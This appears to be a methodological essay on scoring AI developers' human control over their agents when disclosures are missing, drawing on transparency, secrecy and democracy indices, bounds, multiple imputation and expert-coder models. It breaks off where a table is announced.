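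Outsiders don't know which AI developers measure human review, so a company with a bad figure can easily pass for one with no figure. A company may even decide not to measure so that it can honestly say it doesn't know. Requiring companies to choose between "we do not know" and "we will not say" on a questionnaire makes it harder for them to hide that they have a figure, at least if they won't lie.

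The most serious problem for AI is that outsiders can't check developers' claims. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, notes that his results depend on managers being able to make verifiable announcements, and that many other studies assume nobody will believe such announcements unless managers also send a costly signal. If any developer can claim a 4 without consequences, readers will discount the claim, and a company that deserves a 4 gains little by saying so, so even the best company may stay silent. Independent audits would restore part of the argument, because a company with good control could prove it. A company's refusal to be audited would then count against it more than its silence does now.

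A company may also stay silent because it is unsure what its audience wants to hear, which *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) discusses for firms in general. If an AI developer announces that engineers read every change its agents make, it may reassure regulators but lead investors to conclude that it is slow to automate. By saying nothing, the developer avoids disappointing either group.

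Finally, the audience has to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in laboratory experiments where one player had private information and could choose to show it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the uninformed players weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they repeatedly got feedback, and the informed players predicted this fairly well. A coder who routinely gives a silent developer a middling score may be making the same mistake. Coders would get at least some feedback if they checked every year what had since come out about earlier blanks.

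What a company's silence suggests also depends on the kind of news people expect it to announce. *No news is good news* models managers who could face lawsuits over bad news. In this model, a silent firm looks bad when investors expect firms to announce good news, and good when they expect firms to announce bad news.

In a human control index, the meaning of a developer's silence depends on what is missing. A developer would like to publish a high rate of human review, so silence about that rate is mildly worrying. Some laws require developers to report incidents, so it is slightly reassuring if a developer has reported none to California, but the state defines incidents narrowly and a company can't report what it hasn't noticed.

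### Putting a number on silence

A coder can calculate how much a developer's silence should count. This takes three guesses: the chance that control is poor before anyone notices the silence (p), how often poorly controlled developers stay silent (a), and how often well-controlled ones do (b). Bayes' rule then gives the new chance that control is poor:

P(poor | silent) = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

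Suppose 50 of 100 developers have poor control over their AI, and 45 of those 50 stay silent. If 30 of the 50 developers with good control also stay silent, then 45 of the 75 silent developers have poor control, so a developer's silence raises the chance that it has poor control from 50% to 60%. If only five of the developers with good control stay silent, then 45 of the 50 silent developers have poor control, and the chance rises to 90%.

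The table shows these two cases and two others, always starting from an even chance.

| Poorly controlled developers that stay silent | Well-controlled developers that stay silent | Chance of poor control if silent | Chance of poor control if the developer publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 90% | 40% | 80% |

The poorly controlled developers behave identically in the top three rows, so the meaning of silence there depends on how common it is among the well-controlled ones. In the bottom row, silence is even a good sign. That could happen if the companies with the strictest internal security were also the most secretive, though there is no evidence that they are.

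In the second row, which seems closest to the present situation, coders learn more from a developer that publishes than from one that doesn't. Publication shifts their estimate of the chance of poor control by 30 percentage points, and silence shifts it by 10. The table treats publication as a yes or no, but a real coder would also read what the developer wrote.

The percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. But silence is common. Most of the companies that returned the Future of Life Institute's survey skipped the question about testing before internal deployment, and most products in the AI Agent Index had no published results from outside testers. It seems unrealistic to assume that only a tenth of developers with well-controlled AI stay silent.

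The meaning of a developer's silence could change quickly. If most large developers began to publish their review rates every quarter, the few that didn't would look much worse than they do today, even though their own conduct would be the same. Coders should therefore re-estimate disclosure rates each year, separately for each indicator. A developer that stops publishing a figure deserves more suspicion than one that has never published it, because it can't claim that it never publishes such things.

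Coders must also avoid counting one silence several times. In the second row, a blank multiplies the odds of poor control by 1.5, since 90% divided by 60% is 1.5. Five independent blanks would multiply the odds by about 7.6 and raise the chance of poor control from 50% to 88%. But if one lawyer decided that the company would answer none of the five questions, the blanks reflect a single decision, and the chance should rise only to about 60%.

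### What missing statistics reveal about governments

Governments also choose what to report about themselves, and political scientists have used the gaps to measure transparency. In *Measuring Transparency*, Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2014) built an index, known as HRV, of how readily governments collect and release economic data. They sum up the approach as "missing data are data" in their book *Information, Democracy, and Autocracy*.

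The original index covers 125 countries from 1980 to 2010 and 240 variables in a World Bank database. For every country, year and variable, it records only whether the database has a figure, not whether the figure is good or bad. The World Bank and the organizations that supply it check the figures and leave out those that don't meet their standards, so a government can't improve its score by submitting figures that are obviously made up.

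Some figures are easier to report than others, so the index does more than count gaps. It uses item response theory, the method that test designers use to estimate a student's ability from questions of varying difficulty. The chance that a country reports a given item is

P(reported) = 1 / (1 + e^−(δ + βT))

Here T is the country's transparency in that year, δ is higher for items that countries report more often, and β is how strongly reporting this item is associated with reporting the others. With δ at 0 and β at 1, raising T from 0 to 2 increases the chance of a report from 50% to 88%. With β at 0.1, it increases only to 55%, so whether a country reports that item is weak evidence of its transparency.

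The measure seems to capture something real. Hollyer and colleagues found that it predicted a risk-rating firm's scores for law and order and for the quality of the bureaucracy better than newspaper circulation, another common measure of how well informed a public is, especially in autocracies. It was about as good as circulation at predicting corruption. In the book, they found that democracies report more than autocracies, and that countries that report more attract more investment. They also found that democracies that report more are more likely to survive, while autocracies that report more face more mass unrest but fewer coups, perhaps because the ruling elite unites when crowds threaten it.

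An AI index would share a weakness of the transparency index, which can record late reporting as a loss of transparency. *Measuring Transparency, Again* (Hollyer, Ge and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt the index from newer World Bank data, with 228 variables and 149 countries. The old version had shown transparency falling sharply around the world from 2008 to 2010, during the financial crisis. The fall disappeared in the new version because many governments had reported late and the World Bank had filled in their figures afterward. The original index had left out the latest two years to allow for delays, but the update had to leave out about five.

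When the earlier analyses were repeated with the new index, 39 of 40 estimates stayed within the original margins of error. But most of the results linking transparency to the survival of democracies were no longer statistically significant, so the evidence for that link is now weaker.

Late reporting makes developers seem more secretive in the latest years than they really were, and hidden incidents make their record in those years look too good. An index that lowered scores for silence but counted incidents only once they became known would contain both errors, and nobody could be sure that they cancelled out.

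Bau, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Debt Transparency in Developing Countries*, used the same method for public debt in 113 countries from 1994 to 2022. They found that governments report less when they expect an election soon, but not before irregular or unexpected elections, which give them no time to prepare. A finance ministry is unlikely to lose its ability to count debt just before each scheduled election, so at least some of these gaps must be deliberate. Similarly, if an AI developer published its review rate every quarter except just before selling shares to the public, a coder would have good reason to think it was withholding the figure.

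The comparison with governments has limits because the HRV index measures openness, and a country whose economy is doing very badly can still publish complete statistics. The research shows that patterns of silence are evidence about a government in general. It doesn't show that a particular missing figure was bad, and a coder would need to know that to lower a score for human control.

There is also far less data on AI developers. The original HRV index uses 930,000 entries. Asking nine developers ten questions a year would produce 90 entries annually, too few to estimate how revealing each question is. The World Bank collects and checks the same figures from every country every year, and nobody does this for AI companies.

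In one respect, though, AI developers have less excuse than governments. Hollyer and colleagues point out that some states are too poor to collect the data, while others could report it and choose not to. A leading AI company has plenty of money and can log what its agents do. If it doesn't know how many of the agents' changes a person read, it has probably decided that finding out isn't worth the effort.

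### Five reasons for a blank

The points above apply to companies that choose to say nothing, but a blank in a coder's spreadsheet can have other causes, so the index should make coders choose one of five codes.

| Code | What happened | Example | What it suggests about human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The developer has the information and doesn't release it | Whether OpenAI's staff still use GPT-6.1 Astra, if a coder asks and gets no answer | Possibly bad, depending on how usual silence is |
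| Unknown | As far as the coder can tell, nobody has collected the information | Whether engineers understood the code they approved | The developer may lack information it needs to stay in control |
| Never asked | Nobody put the question to the developer | How often people look at what agents did, which the Future of Life Institute's survey left out | Almost nothing |
| Not applicable | The question doesn't fit the developer | When outside tests took place at Z.ai, which had commissioned none | Nothing on this question |
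| Not found | The information is public, but the coder missed it | Google DeepMind's answers on whistleblowing, for a coder who doesn't look in the previous edition of the survey | Nothing |

Coders should first rule out causes of silence that have little to do with the developer's choices, starting with a question that doesn't apply to it. Bau and colleagues removed 82 variables from their data as irrelevant, including figures on debt relief, which only countries with forgiven debts can report. Keeping these could have made countries that never needed relief look secretive.

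Next, coders should check whether anyone asked the developer for the missing information. Carpenter and Smuk describe a study of sudden infant death that combined data from five earlier studies, three of which had not collected information on parents' alcohol and drug use. As a result, about 60% of the data on alcohol and drug use was missing. But the researchers who planned those three studies had decided not to collect it, so the gap was unlikely to depend on which babies had died, and the remaining data could still give valid results. Missing answers are similarly harmless if an index left the question out for every developer. If only some developers received the question, coders should send it to the others before comparing them.

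No "not found" entry should remain in a published index, but some will, because some of these documents run to nearly 200 pages and others are in Chinese. A second coder can search independently. If each coder independently misses a fifth of the relevant passages, both will miss only 4%. In practice the share will be higher, since a passage that is hard for one coder to find is usually hard for the other. Index staff could also send each developer its list of blanks and ask for links to anything the coders overlooked.

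"Withheld" and "unknown" are the hardest to tell apart, as Dye's argument implies. Sometimes the coder can infer that the information exists. For example, a company has to set its agents' permissions for the software to work, so it could produce a list of them. In other cases, the company may have published the same figure the year before, a law may require it to keep the record, or a former employee may have seen the information. A company would have to make a special effort to measure something like reviewers' understanding, so "unknown" is more plausible there unless there are signs that the company has done so.

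If none of this helps, the coder should ask the company, note the date and the reply, and give the code a confidence rating. Like any other rating, the code can be wrong. In June 2026, for example, a coder might have entered "unknown" for file uploads by OpenAI's agents, although the company had already found one such upload.

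## How to score missing information

A reason code explains why an indicator is blank, but the developer's overall score depends on how the index counts the blanks. For example, suppose two hypothetical developers are scored from 0 to 4 on each of five indicators. Developer A scores 3, 3 and 2 on three indicators and withholds information on the other two. Developer B scores 2 on all five.

B's average is 2. A's known scores add up to 8, which can produce three different averages:

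- Dropping the two blanks gives 8/3, or 2.67.
- Counting them as zeros gives 8/5, or 1.6.
- Filling each with an industry mean of 2 gives 12/5, or 2.4.

A beats B under two of these rules and loses under the other, although nobody disagrees about the evidence.

### What existing indices do with a blank

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives no credit for missing information. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company discloses the information. What the company discloses often doesn't affect the score. For example, a company that reports using an enormous amount of energy to train its model gets the same point as one that reports using little. By this method, A would get three points out of five and B would get all five. If a human control index applied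 the same rule to its own scale, A's missing items would count as zeros and A would score 1.6.

Wan and colleagues make an exception for companies that can't answer. A developer that trains on rented computers may not know how much energy they used, so it gets the point if it says it doesn't know and names who has the figure.

The Financial Secrecy Index treats missing information as evidence of secrecy. It scores 141 jurisdictions from 0 to 100 by averaging 20 indicators, with higher scores for more secrecy. Tax Justice Network's *Financial Secrecy Index Methodology* (2025) calls its rule for unanswered questions the "unknown-is-secrecy principle". If a jurisdiction doesn't answer a survey question and the researchers can't find the answer in public sources, they enter "unknown" and, with special cases for some indicators, generally raise the secrecy score. For example, they add 20 points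 on banking secrecy unless they are certain that the jurisdiction can't imprison people for breaching it.

A scoring table in an earlier edition, Tax Justice Network's *Recorded Company Ownership* (2018), puts countries whose records of companies' real owners are unknown in the same row as countries whose records are incomplete, and gives both a secrecy score of 90% or 100%. A country with an excellent register that the researchers couldn't confirm would have scored as badly as one with no register. On a human control scale, the worst score is 0, so A would again get 1.6.

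The Government Defence Integrity Index (GDI) measures how well 86 countries guard against corruption in their armed forces and defense ministries. Its indicators have five levels, like those of the human control index. The legend of Transparency International's *GDI 2020 Ranking* has separate codes for "not enough information", "not applicable" and indicators that the organization doesn't score for any country. If the average leaves out a blank coded "not enough information", A gets 2.67.

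A government could then improve its score by hiding its worst practices. Perhaps for this reason, Transparency International Defence & Security's *Government Defence Integrity Index Methods Paper* (2020) says that assessors use the separate code for unscored indicators sparingly. The organization considers a lack of transparency in defense as great a corruption risk as a lack of proper structures, and it penalizes secrecy by taking the amount of verifiable information into account when it scores each question.

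Polity, a long-running dataset on how democratic or autocratic countries are, scores most years from −10 to +10. For other years, the Center for Systemic Peace, which compiles the data, uses special codes, with −66 for foreign interruption, −77 for a collapse of central authority and −88 for a regime transition. These codes describe a country's condition, and coders may know a great deal about it when they use one. For example, the Center describes the United States as in transition from 1 July 2024, when the Supreme Court granted presidents broad immunity, until at least 20 January 2025. People may dispute that judgment, but plenty of information about American politics was available.

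A human control index could use this kind of code for a developer that merges with another halfway through the year. The code would not fit developer A, which ran its agents as usual but withheld two figures.

Polity's codes also look like ordinary numbers. A careless user who averages nine years at +8 and one year at −88 gets −1.6, which makes a solid democracy look like a mild autocracy. The project offers a revised series that avoids this by replacing some of the codes. If a country goes from −7 to +5 with three years of transition in between, the revised series gives those years −4, −1 and +2. The codebook explains the method, but someone who downloads only the revised column can't tell whether a +2 was assigned by a coder or interpolated. An index should keep its codes as words in a separate column.

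| Index | What it measures | What a blank becomes | A's average under the same rule | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure | No credit | 1.6 | Publishing, often whatever the content |
| Financial Secrecy Index | Secrecy | Usually a worse score | 1.6 | Answering the survey and publishing the rules |
| Government Defence Integrity Index | Risk of corruption in defense | "Not enough information" | 2.67, if the blank drops out | Hiding bad practices, if assessors use the code often |
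| Polity | Patterns of political authority | A code for interruption, collapse or transition | None, because no code fits | Very little, since no government collapses to protect its score |

Suppose A's withheld scores are 1 and 0, so its true average is 1.8. Withholding them raises its average to 2.67 if the index drops blanks and to 2.4 if it fills each blank with a 2, but lowers it to 1.6 if the index counts blanks as zeros. A company that knows its own scores would withhold every score below the fill value, so an index that fills blanks with the industry mean lets every developer look average on its worst indicators.

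Penalizing blanks makes sense for the Foundation Model Transparency Index and largely for the Financial Secrecy Index, because they measure openness or secrecy. A human control index measures control over AI, so it needs a rule that doesn't assume what A's withheld information would show.

### Scores as ranges

The economist Charles Manski has argued since the late 1980s that researchers should first work out what their data establish without guessing the missing values. They should then add assumptions one at a time, so that readers can see how much of the conclusion comes from each.

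A's average can be split into a part that coders know and a part that they don't:

average = 0.6 × 2.67 + 0.4 × (average of the withheld scores)

We know every number here from the evidence except the last, which must be between 0 and 4 on this scale. A's average must therefore be between 1.6 and 3.2. These lowest and highest possible scores are A's bounds.

On a scale from 0 to 4, the distance between the bounds is 4 × (1 − evidence coverage) if the coders know nothing about the missing information. This is 1.6 points with 60% coverage and 0.8 with 80%. Adding coders doesn't narrow the bounds the way interviewing more people narrows a poll's margin of error, because the coders all read the same documents. Bounds of 1.6 and 3.2 would stay the same even with a hundred coders.

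B's score of 2 lies inside A's range, so the bounds don't determine which developer ranks higher. A is ahead only if its two withheld scores add up to 3 or more. Of the 25 possible pairs of scores, 19 put A ahead, three produce a tie and three put A behind. Concluding from these counts that A is probably better assumes that every pair is equally likely. If companies withhold only scores of 0 and 1, four pairs are possible, and A is behind in three and tied in one.

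The next table shows how A's range changes as coders learn or assume more.

| What coders learn or assume | Evidence or assumption | A's range | Compared with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the scale | Neither | 1.6–3.2 | Undecided |
| A verified leak rules out a 4 on one withheld indicator | Evidence | 1.6–3.0 | Undecided |
| A verified leak shows that one withheld score is a 1 | Evidence | 1.8–2.6 | Undecided |
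| An auditor confirms that both withheld scores are at least 2 | Evidence | 2.4–3.2 | A is ahead |
| The withheld scores average no more than the published ones, so they add up to 5 at most | Assumption | 1.6–2.6 | Undecided |
| Both withheld scores are 0 or 1 | Assumption | 1.6–2.0 | B is ahead or level |

Stronger assumptions give narrower but less credible ranges, a trade-off that Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. Evidence should narrow the published range. For example, twelve verified cases of unreviewed changes would rule out a score of 4. A range that depends on an assumption may also be worth printing, but on a separate line that states the assumption.

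### If the weakest part decides

An average lets A's two 3s make up for a failure elsewhere. Someone who thinks control is only as good as its weakest part would use the lowest score instead. Coppedge and colleagues trace this view in political science to Giovanni Sartori, who held that every defining attribute of a concept is necessary to it.

B's lowest score is 2. A has published a 2 and withheld two indicators, either of which could be as low as 0, so its lowest score is between 0 and 2. A can tie with B but can't beat it.

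| Treatment of A's blanks | Average of A | Ranking by average | Lowest score of A | Ranking by lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 2.67 | A ahead | 2 | Level |
| Count them as zeros | 1.6 | B ahead | 0 | B ahead |
| Fill them with a 2 | 2.4 | A ahead | 2 | Level |
| Show the bounds | 1.6–3.2 | Undecided | 0–2 | B ahead or level |

V-Dem's compromise, the midpoint between an average and a product, doesn't show whether A or B ranks higher. If each score is divided by 4 to give a scale from 0 to 1, A's average is between 0.4 and 0.8 and its product is between 0 and 0.28, so its midpoint is between 0.2 and 0.54. B's midpoint is 0.27, which again falls inside A's range.

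The choice of formula matters little when scoring democracy. Coppedge and colleagues report that several versions of their electoral index correlate at 0.94 to 0.99 with the official one, because most of the components rise and fall together. Nobody knows whether the parts of human control do the same. A company could easily have careful reviewers but no tested way to shut its agents down.

Taking the lowest score also means that some blanks don't affect the result. A developer with a verified 0 on one indicator gets a 0 overall, whatever its other four scores are. But if readers ignore blanks, a developer still gains by withholding any score below its lowest published one, so an index based on the lowest score needs bounds as much as an average does.

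Tax Justice Network applies a weakest-link rule inside each indicator too. If a country offers three types of company and only two of them must publish their accounts online, the country counts as not requiring publication. This rule would suit an indicator of whether people can stop AI agents, since one team whose agents nobody can halt may be enough to cause a disaster, but it would not suit the example indicator, which measures the share of work that people review across the whole company.

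### When filling the gaps is defensible

Some users need a single number for every developer, for instance to study whether companies with more human control have fewer incidents, so missing values have to be filled in. This imputation is silent if users can't tell the filled values from the observed ones, and declared if the index marks the filled values and explains where they came from. InCiSE, an index of how effective countries' civil services are, describes its approach to missing data separately for each of its 12 indicators, so a reader who distrusts the method for one indicator can leave that indicator out.

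A single filled-in value looks more certain than it is, even when the report declares that it was filled in. Multiple imputation, developed by Donald Rubin, fills each gap many times with different plausible values. It could work for A as follows.

1. The analyst looks at developers that published the two indicators. Suppose a quarter of them scored 1, half scored 2 and a quarter scored 3.
2. A computer draws two scores at random in those proportions, puts them in A's blanks and calculates A's average.
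3. It does this again several times. Five rounds might give 2.4, 2.2, 2.6, 2.4 and 2.8.
4. The analyst reports the mean of the five results, 2.48, together with their spread.

Rubin's formula for the total uncertainty is

T = W + (1 + 1/m) × D

Here m is the number of rounds, D is the variance of the results between rounds, and W is the variance that would remain if nothing were missing, such as from disagreement between coders. D is 0.052 in this example. If W is 0.04, then T is about 0.10 and its square root, the standard error, is 0.32. An analyst who filled the gaps once and treated the filled-in values as known would report a standard error of 0.20, the square root of W alone. A proper version would also vary the proportions in step 1 from round to round, since a handful of developers is too few to estimate them precisely.

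Over many rounds, A scores higher than B 94% of the time and ties the other 6%. This result settles what the bounds left open only by assuming that developers with something to withhold score like those that publish.

The analyst can test this assumption by lowering every imputed score by one point, so that a quarter of the draws are 0, half are 1 and a quarter are 2. A now wins 31% of the time, loses 31% and ties 38%. Since a one-point change takes A from a near-certain win to equal chances of winning and losing, the ranking depends mostly on how strongly people suspect A of staying silent to hide low scores. An index that publishes imputed scores should always publish a test like this next to them.

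Multiple imputation is sound if whether a score is missing does not depend on the score itself, after accounting for the variables in the model, such as company size. It also requires enough comparable developers and other indicators that help predict the missing one. The first condition probably fails for scores coded "withheld", and it is doubtful that nine or so companies are enough for any code. The method is easier to defend if an indicator is missing because the index's staff forgot to send a question to two developers.

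The designers of an index could also create harmless gaps on purpose. Suppose they have 40 questions but worry that no company will answer more than 20. They could ask each company 20 questions chosen at random. The unasked questions would then be missing completely at random, so an analyst could estimate the industry's average on all 40. Individual scores would remain uncertain, and a company could still volunteer answers to the other 20.

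### The case for penalizing silence

An index that never lowers scores for missing information encourages developers to withhold more. If missing items score zero, no developer can raise its score by withholding information, and any developer that would earn more than zero on an item gains by publishing the evidence.

There is some evidence that companies respond to being scored. After Wan and colleagues sent each company its initial results, the companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 of the 100 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. In the previous edition, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators.

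Supporters can add that outsiders have no reason to rely on control they can't see. A drug company can't get a medicine approved if it keeps its trials secret, and perhaps an AI developer shouldn't get credit for reviews that nobody can confirm. Secrecy may also weaken control directly, because outsiders can't point out a failure they don't know about. On this view, treating A as a 1.6 is ordinary caution.

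Scoring blanks as zero makes secrecy look the same as loss of control. Suppose developer C answers every question and scores 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1. Its average is 1.6, the same as A's with zeros for blanks. C's staff leave much of their agents' work unreviewed, while A's known scores are decent and the rest are unknown. A regulator would want to ask C to review more work and A to answer the missing questions, but couldn't tell from the averages which request each developer needs.

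Changes over time would be misleading too. If A publishes its two missing scores next year and both turn out to be 2, its average rises from 1.6 to 2.4. A reader would conclude that human control had improved by 0.8 points, although the company had only published more information. Likewise, a company's score would fall if it stopped publishing. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. A transparency index is right to count that as a decline, but a human control index that treated a similar change the same way would record a loss of control that may not have happened.

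Scoring silence as a 0 also deducts far more than the silence justifies. Under the guesses that seemed closest to the present situation, a developer's silence raised the chance that it has poor control from 50% to 60%. Suppose developers with good control average a 3 on the missing indicator and those with poor control average a 1. A coder would expect a 2 before noticing the silence and should expect 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1, or 1.8, afterward. Silence therefore justifies a deduction of about 0.2 points, a tenth of the 2 points deducted under the zero rule.

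The effect on companies' behavior may not last either. Fourteen companies prepared reports for the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index and only seven for 2025. The average score fell from 58 to about 41, though 55 of the 100 indicators were new and some of the others were stricter. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. Companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, so an index with this rule partly measures how much effort a company puts into taking part.

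The argument about medicines is a good one for regulators, who have to decide whether to allow something. But they can put the burden of proof on the company without building it into the index. The lower end of A's range is 1.6, the same score the zero rule gives, so a cautious regulator can use that number while a researcher uses the whole range.

### A full procedure

An index could handle missing information in the following steps.

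1. The coder enters a score for each indicator. If the evidence narrows the answer without settling it, the coder enters the lowest and highest scores that remain possible.
2. Every blank gets one of the five reason codes from the previous section. Staff send out the questions nobody asked and have a second coder look for missed documents before anyone calculates a score.
3. Staff remove indicators that don't apply and calculate the developer's range from what remains.
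4. The index prints evidence coverage right beside the range, both overall and for each of the four parts of human control.
5. The index publishes a separate transparency score, the share of applicable questions that the developer answered.
6. If coverage is below a minimum, the index publishes no overall score. It still lists the developer, with its individual indicators and the codes for its blanks.

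"Not applicable" needs a strict definition because it changes the result. If one of A's blanks didn't apply, A would have four indicators and a range of 2.0 to 3.0, so it couldn't fall below B. Existing indices treat such cases differently. Under Transparency International's *2020 GDI Questionnaire* (2019), a country with no parliamentary defense committee gets a 0 for the committee's formal powers, and the assessor marks the committee's expertise and oversight work as not applicable. Tax Justice Network gives a jurisdiction with no income tax, and so no rulings to publish, the maximum secrecy score for unpublished tax rulings because it regards the lack of a tax as at least as risky.

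Coders should mark a human control item "not applicable" if there is nothing to control, as when a developer let no agents change its training code. They should never do so because the control itself is missing. A company with no shutdown procedure can't have tested one, but it should still get a 0 on stopping. Otherwise, a company could raise its average by abolishing its procedure.

Coverage and transparency will often be close, but only coverage counts information that A didn't provide itself. If a verified leak shows that one of A's withheld scores is a 1, A's coverage rises from 60% to 80% and its range narrows to 1.8–2.6, while its transparency score stays at 60%. A written reply counts toward both, even if the coder has little confidence in it.

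A developer that answers "we do not know" is harder to score. Wan and colleagues' exception works for energy use because someone else has the figure. Only the developer can count how many changes its engineers read, so full credit for not knowing would reward companies that choose not to measure. The transparency score can still count the reply as an answer, provided the index has another indicator for whether the developer measures human review at all. A company that says it does not know would then get a low score on that indicator, based on its own reply.

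Any minimum for coverage will be somewhat arbitrary, but a reasonable choice would be 60% of indicators overall and half of those in each part of control. At 60%, the range can cover 1.6 of the scale's four points, and at much lower coverage it is too wide to be very informative. The minimum for each part prevents a developer from getting a total score with excellent coverage of reviewing and none of stopping. For example, suppose there are 20 indicators, five for each part, and a developer has evidence on all but the five for stopping. Its overall coverage would be 75%, but it should get scores for the other three parts and no total.

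In print, the two developers might look like this.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Human control, average | 1.6–3.2 | 2.0 |
| Human control, weakest indicator | 0–2 | 2 |
| Evidence coverage | 60% | 100% |
| Transparency | 60% | 100% |
| Blanks | Two withheld | None |

The transparency row achieves what the penalty was meant to achieve. A scores badly on it, and journalists can report that without anyone having to claim that A's engineers have lost control of anything. The AI Safety Index's experts, who could hardly tell poor transparency from poor practice, might have found it easier to give two separate scores than one.

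### Wide ranges, strategic silence and midpoints

A's range of 1.6 to 3.2 is wide because A withheld 40% of the evidence, and any narrower range would be a guess. Users will complain that a range this wide is no use to them, but it can still separate developers that are far apart. A developer that scores 4, 4 and 4 and withholds two items has a range of 2.4 to 4.0, so it is certainly ahead of B. If it scored 0, 1 and 0 instead, its range would be 0.2 to 1.8 and it would certainly be behind B.

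The index can also narrow its ranges by not scoring indicators that will be blank for almost everyone, such as whether reviewers understood the code they approved. In an index of five indicators, each complete blank adds 0.8 points to the range. Transparency International Defence & Security leaves a few indicators, including public trust in the defense establishment, unscored for every country because it hasn't found a fair way to score them. It describes them in words instead. A human control index could do the same with reviewers' understanding until somebody starts to audit it, though it would have to avoid dropping every indicator that companies prefer not to answer.

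Trends are often clearer than the ranges suggest. Suppose A's published scores fall from 3, 3 and 2 to 2, 2 and 1, while it still withholds the same two indicators. Its range moves from 1.6–3.2 to 1.0–2.6. The ranges overlap, so the overall average could have risen, but all three visible indicators have worsened. The index should report this as a decline in three of the five indicators.

Strategic withholding is harder to deal with. A developer with scores of 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0 has a true average of 1.8. If it withholds the last two, readers see a range of 1.6–3.2 and may assume the average is higher than it is. Its transparency drops from 100% to 60%, which is a real penalty, but a company might gladly accept that to avoid press coverage of a 0.

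Two additions would make hiding evidence less attractive. The index's publishers could print the range that assumes withheld scores average no more than published ones, which for A is 1.6–2.6. The company could widen the range again by proving that its hidden scores are better. The publishers could also promise to revise the old score if a withheld figure comes out later, and to note that the company had it all along. Neither addition will stop a company that expects its evidence to stay secret, and only audits or legal duties are likely to.

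A developer with very low scores might try to avoid an overall score by withholding enough information to fall below the minimum coverage. The table should still list that developer. Its entry could read "no score: three of five indicators withheld", which would look bad beside competitors' complete rows. If information is missing because the assessors never requested it, the entry should give that reason instead. If the overall score is the lowest indicator score, a verified 0 on one indicator should be reported as the overall score even when all the others are missing, since no further evidence could change it.

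Many users will ignore all this and take the midpoint of the range. For A that is 2.4, so they will rank A above B. They may not realize that the midpoint also imputes missing scores, giving every completely blank indicator a 2, the middle of the scale. A developer that withholds all five indicators has a range of 0 to 4 and a midpoint of 2, the same as B's score, even though B answered everything. The minimum coverage requirement exists largely to prevent that comparison.

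Readers can still calculate midpoints, but the index could make them less convenient to use by leaving them out of its tables and data files and drawing each range as a plain bar without a dot in the center. It should list developers alphabetically, because sorting by midpoint would create a ranking, and sorting by the lower end would again penalize developers for not disclosing information. The data file could include a column for each pair of developers containing "ahead", "behind", "level" or "undecided", so that journalists can quickly copy a correct comparison.

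Researchers who need one number should get the multiply imputed versions, with the assumptions in the file name if necessary. If an analysis finds that human control reduces incidents in the version that treats withheld scores like published ones, but not in the version that lowers them by a point, they should report both results.

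## Combining coders who have seen different evidence

The ranges for developers A and B took each known score as settled. In practice, several coders would rate every indicator and sometimes disagree. V-Dem's statistical method works well when some coders are stricter or more careless than others. But it can make the score worse when coders disagree because one of them has read a company's review logs and the others have read only its website.

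### V-Dem's measurement model

*The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) explains the four-part model that V-Dem uses to combine about five ratings of a case into one estimate.

1. Every case has a true level, z, that nobody observes directly. For the example indicator, z would be how much of its agents' work a developer's staff really reviewed in a given year. It lies on a continuous scale where 0 is roughly the average case.
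2. Each coder perceives z with some error. A coder's reliability is β, and the typical size of the error is 1/β.
3. Each coder has thresholds, τ, which are the points on the scale where one answer ends and the next begins. A strict coder's thresholds are higher, so a case needs a higher z to earn a 3.
4. The model starts from the confidence-weighted average of the raw ratings, converted to the same scale as z.

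The chance that a coder gives answer k is

P(answer = k) = F(β(τₖ − z)) − F(β(τₖ₋₁ − z))

Here τₖ₋₁ and τₖ are the coder's lower and upper thresholds for answer k, and F is again an S-shaped function, in this case the cumulative normal distribution. The lowest answer has no lower threshold and the highest has no upper one.

Suppose z is 1, and a coder answers 3 whenever she perceives a value between 0.5 and 1.5. Her chance of answering 3 is 38% if her β is 1 and 68% if it is 2. A stricter coder, who answers 3 only when she perceives a value of at least 1.5, would most likely answer 2. If β is close to 0, a coder's answers hardly depend on z.

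A computer works backward from all the ratings to the values of z, β and τ that fit them best. Once it has an estimate of what each coder perceived, the best estimate of z is a weighted average:

z = (m + Σwp) / (1 + Σw)

In this formula, m is the starting estimate, p is what a coder perceived, and w is the coder's weight, which rises with β. The sums include every coder of the case. If five coders each have a weight of 1, the starting estimate has a sixth of the total weight. Confidence ratings affect the result only through m, so they have little influence.

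The model can compare coders' thresholds only if the coders have rated some of the same cases. This is difficult for V-Dem because most of its experts know one country well. About 600 have rated additional countries, 2.5 each on average. Overlap would be easier to get in an AI index, since a coder could reasonably rate all nine or so leading developers.

A coder who rates nine developers over two years gives at most 18 ratings on each indicator, whereas many V-Dem experts have rated a country's whole history since 1900. For its first few years, an AI index should probably publish the individual ratings and their median, and use the measurement model only as a check.

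### When one coder knows more than the others

Suppose five coders score a developer on the example indicator. Four have read only public documents and answer 3. The fifth has seen confidential records, which show that most consequential actions took effect without review, and answers 1. If the records are representative, the correct score is 1. But the mean of the five scores is 2.6, and the median is 3, the same as it would be without the fifth coder.

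Confidence ratings barely help. If the four coders rate their confidence at 50 and the fifth rates hers at 95, the weighted average is 2.36 instead of 2.6. Because the starting estimate counts for a sixth of the final result, that result moves by only about 0.04 points.

The model can even make things worse once it has more cases to learn from. The table shows two possible patterns across four invented developers.

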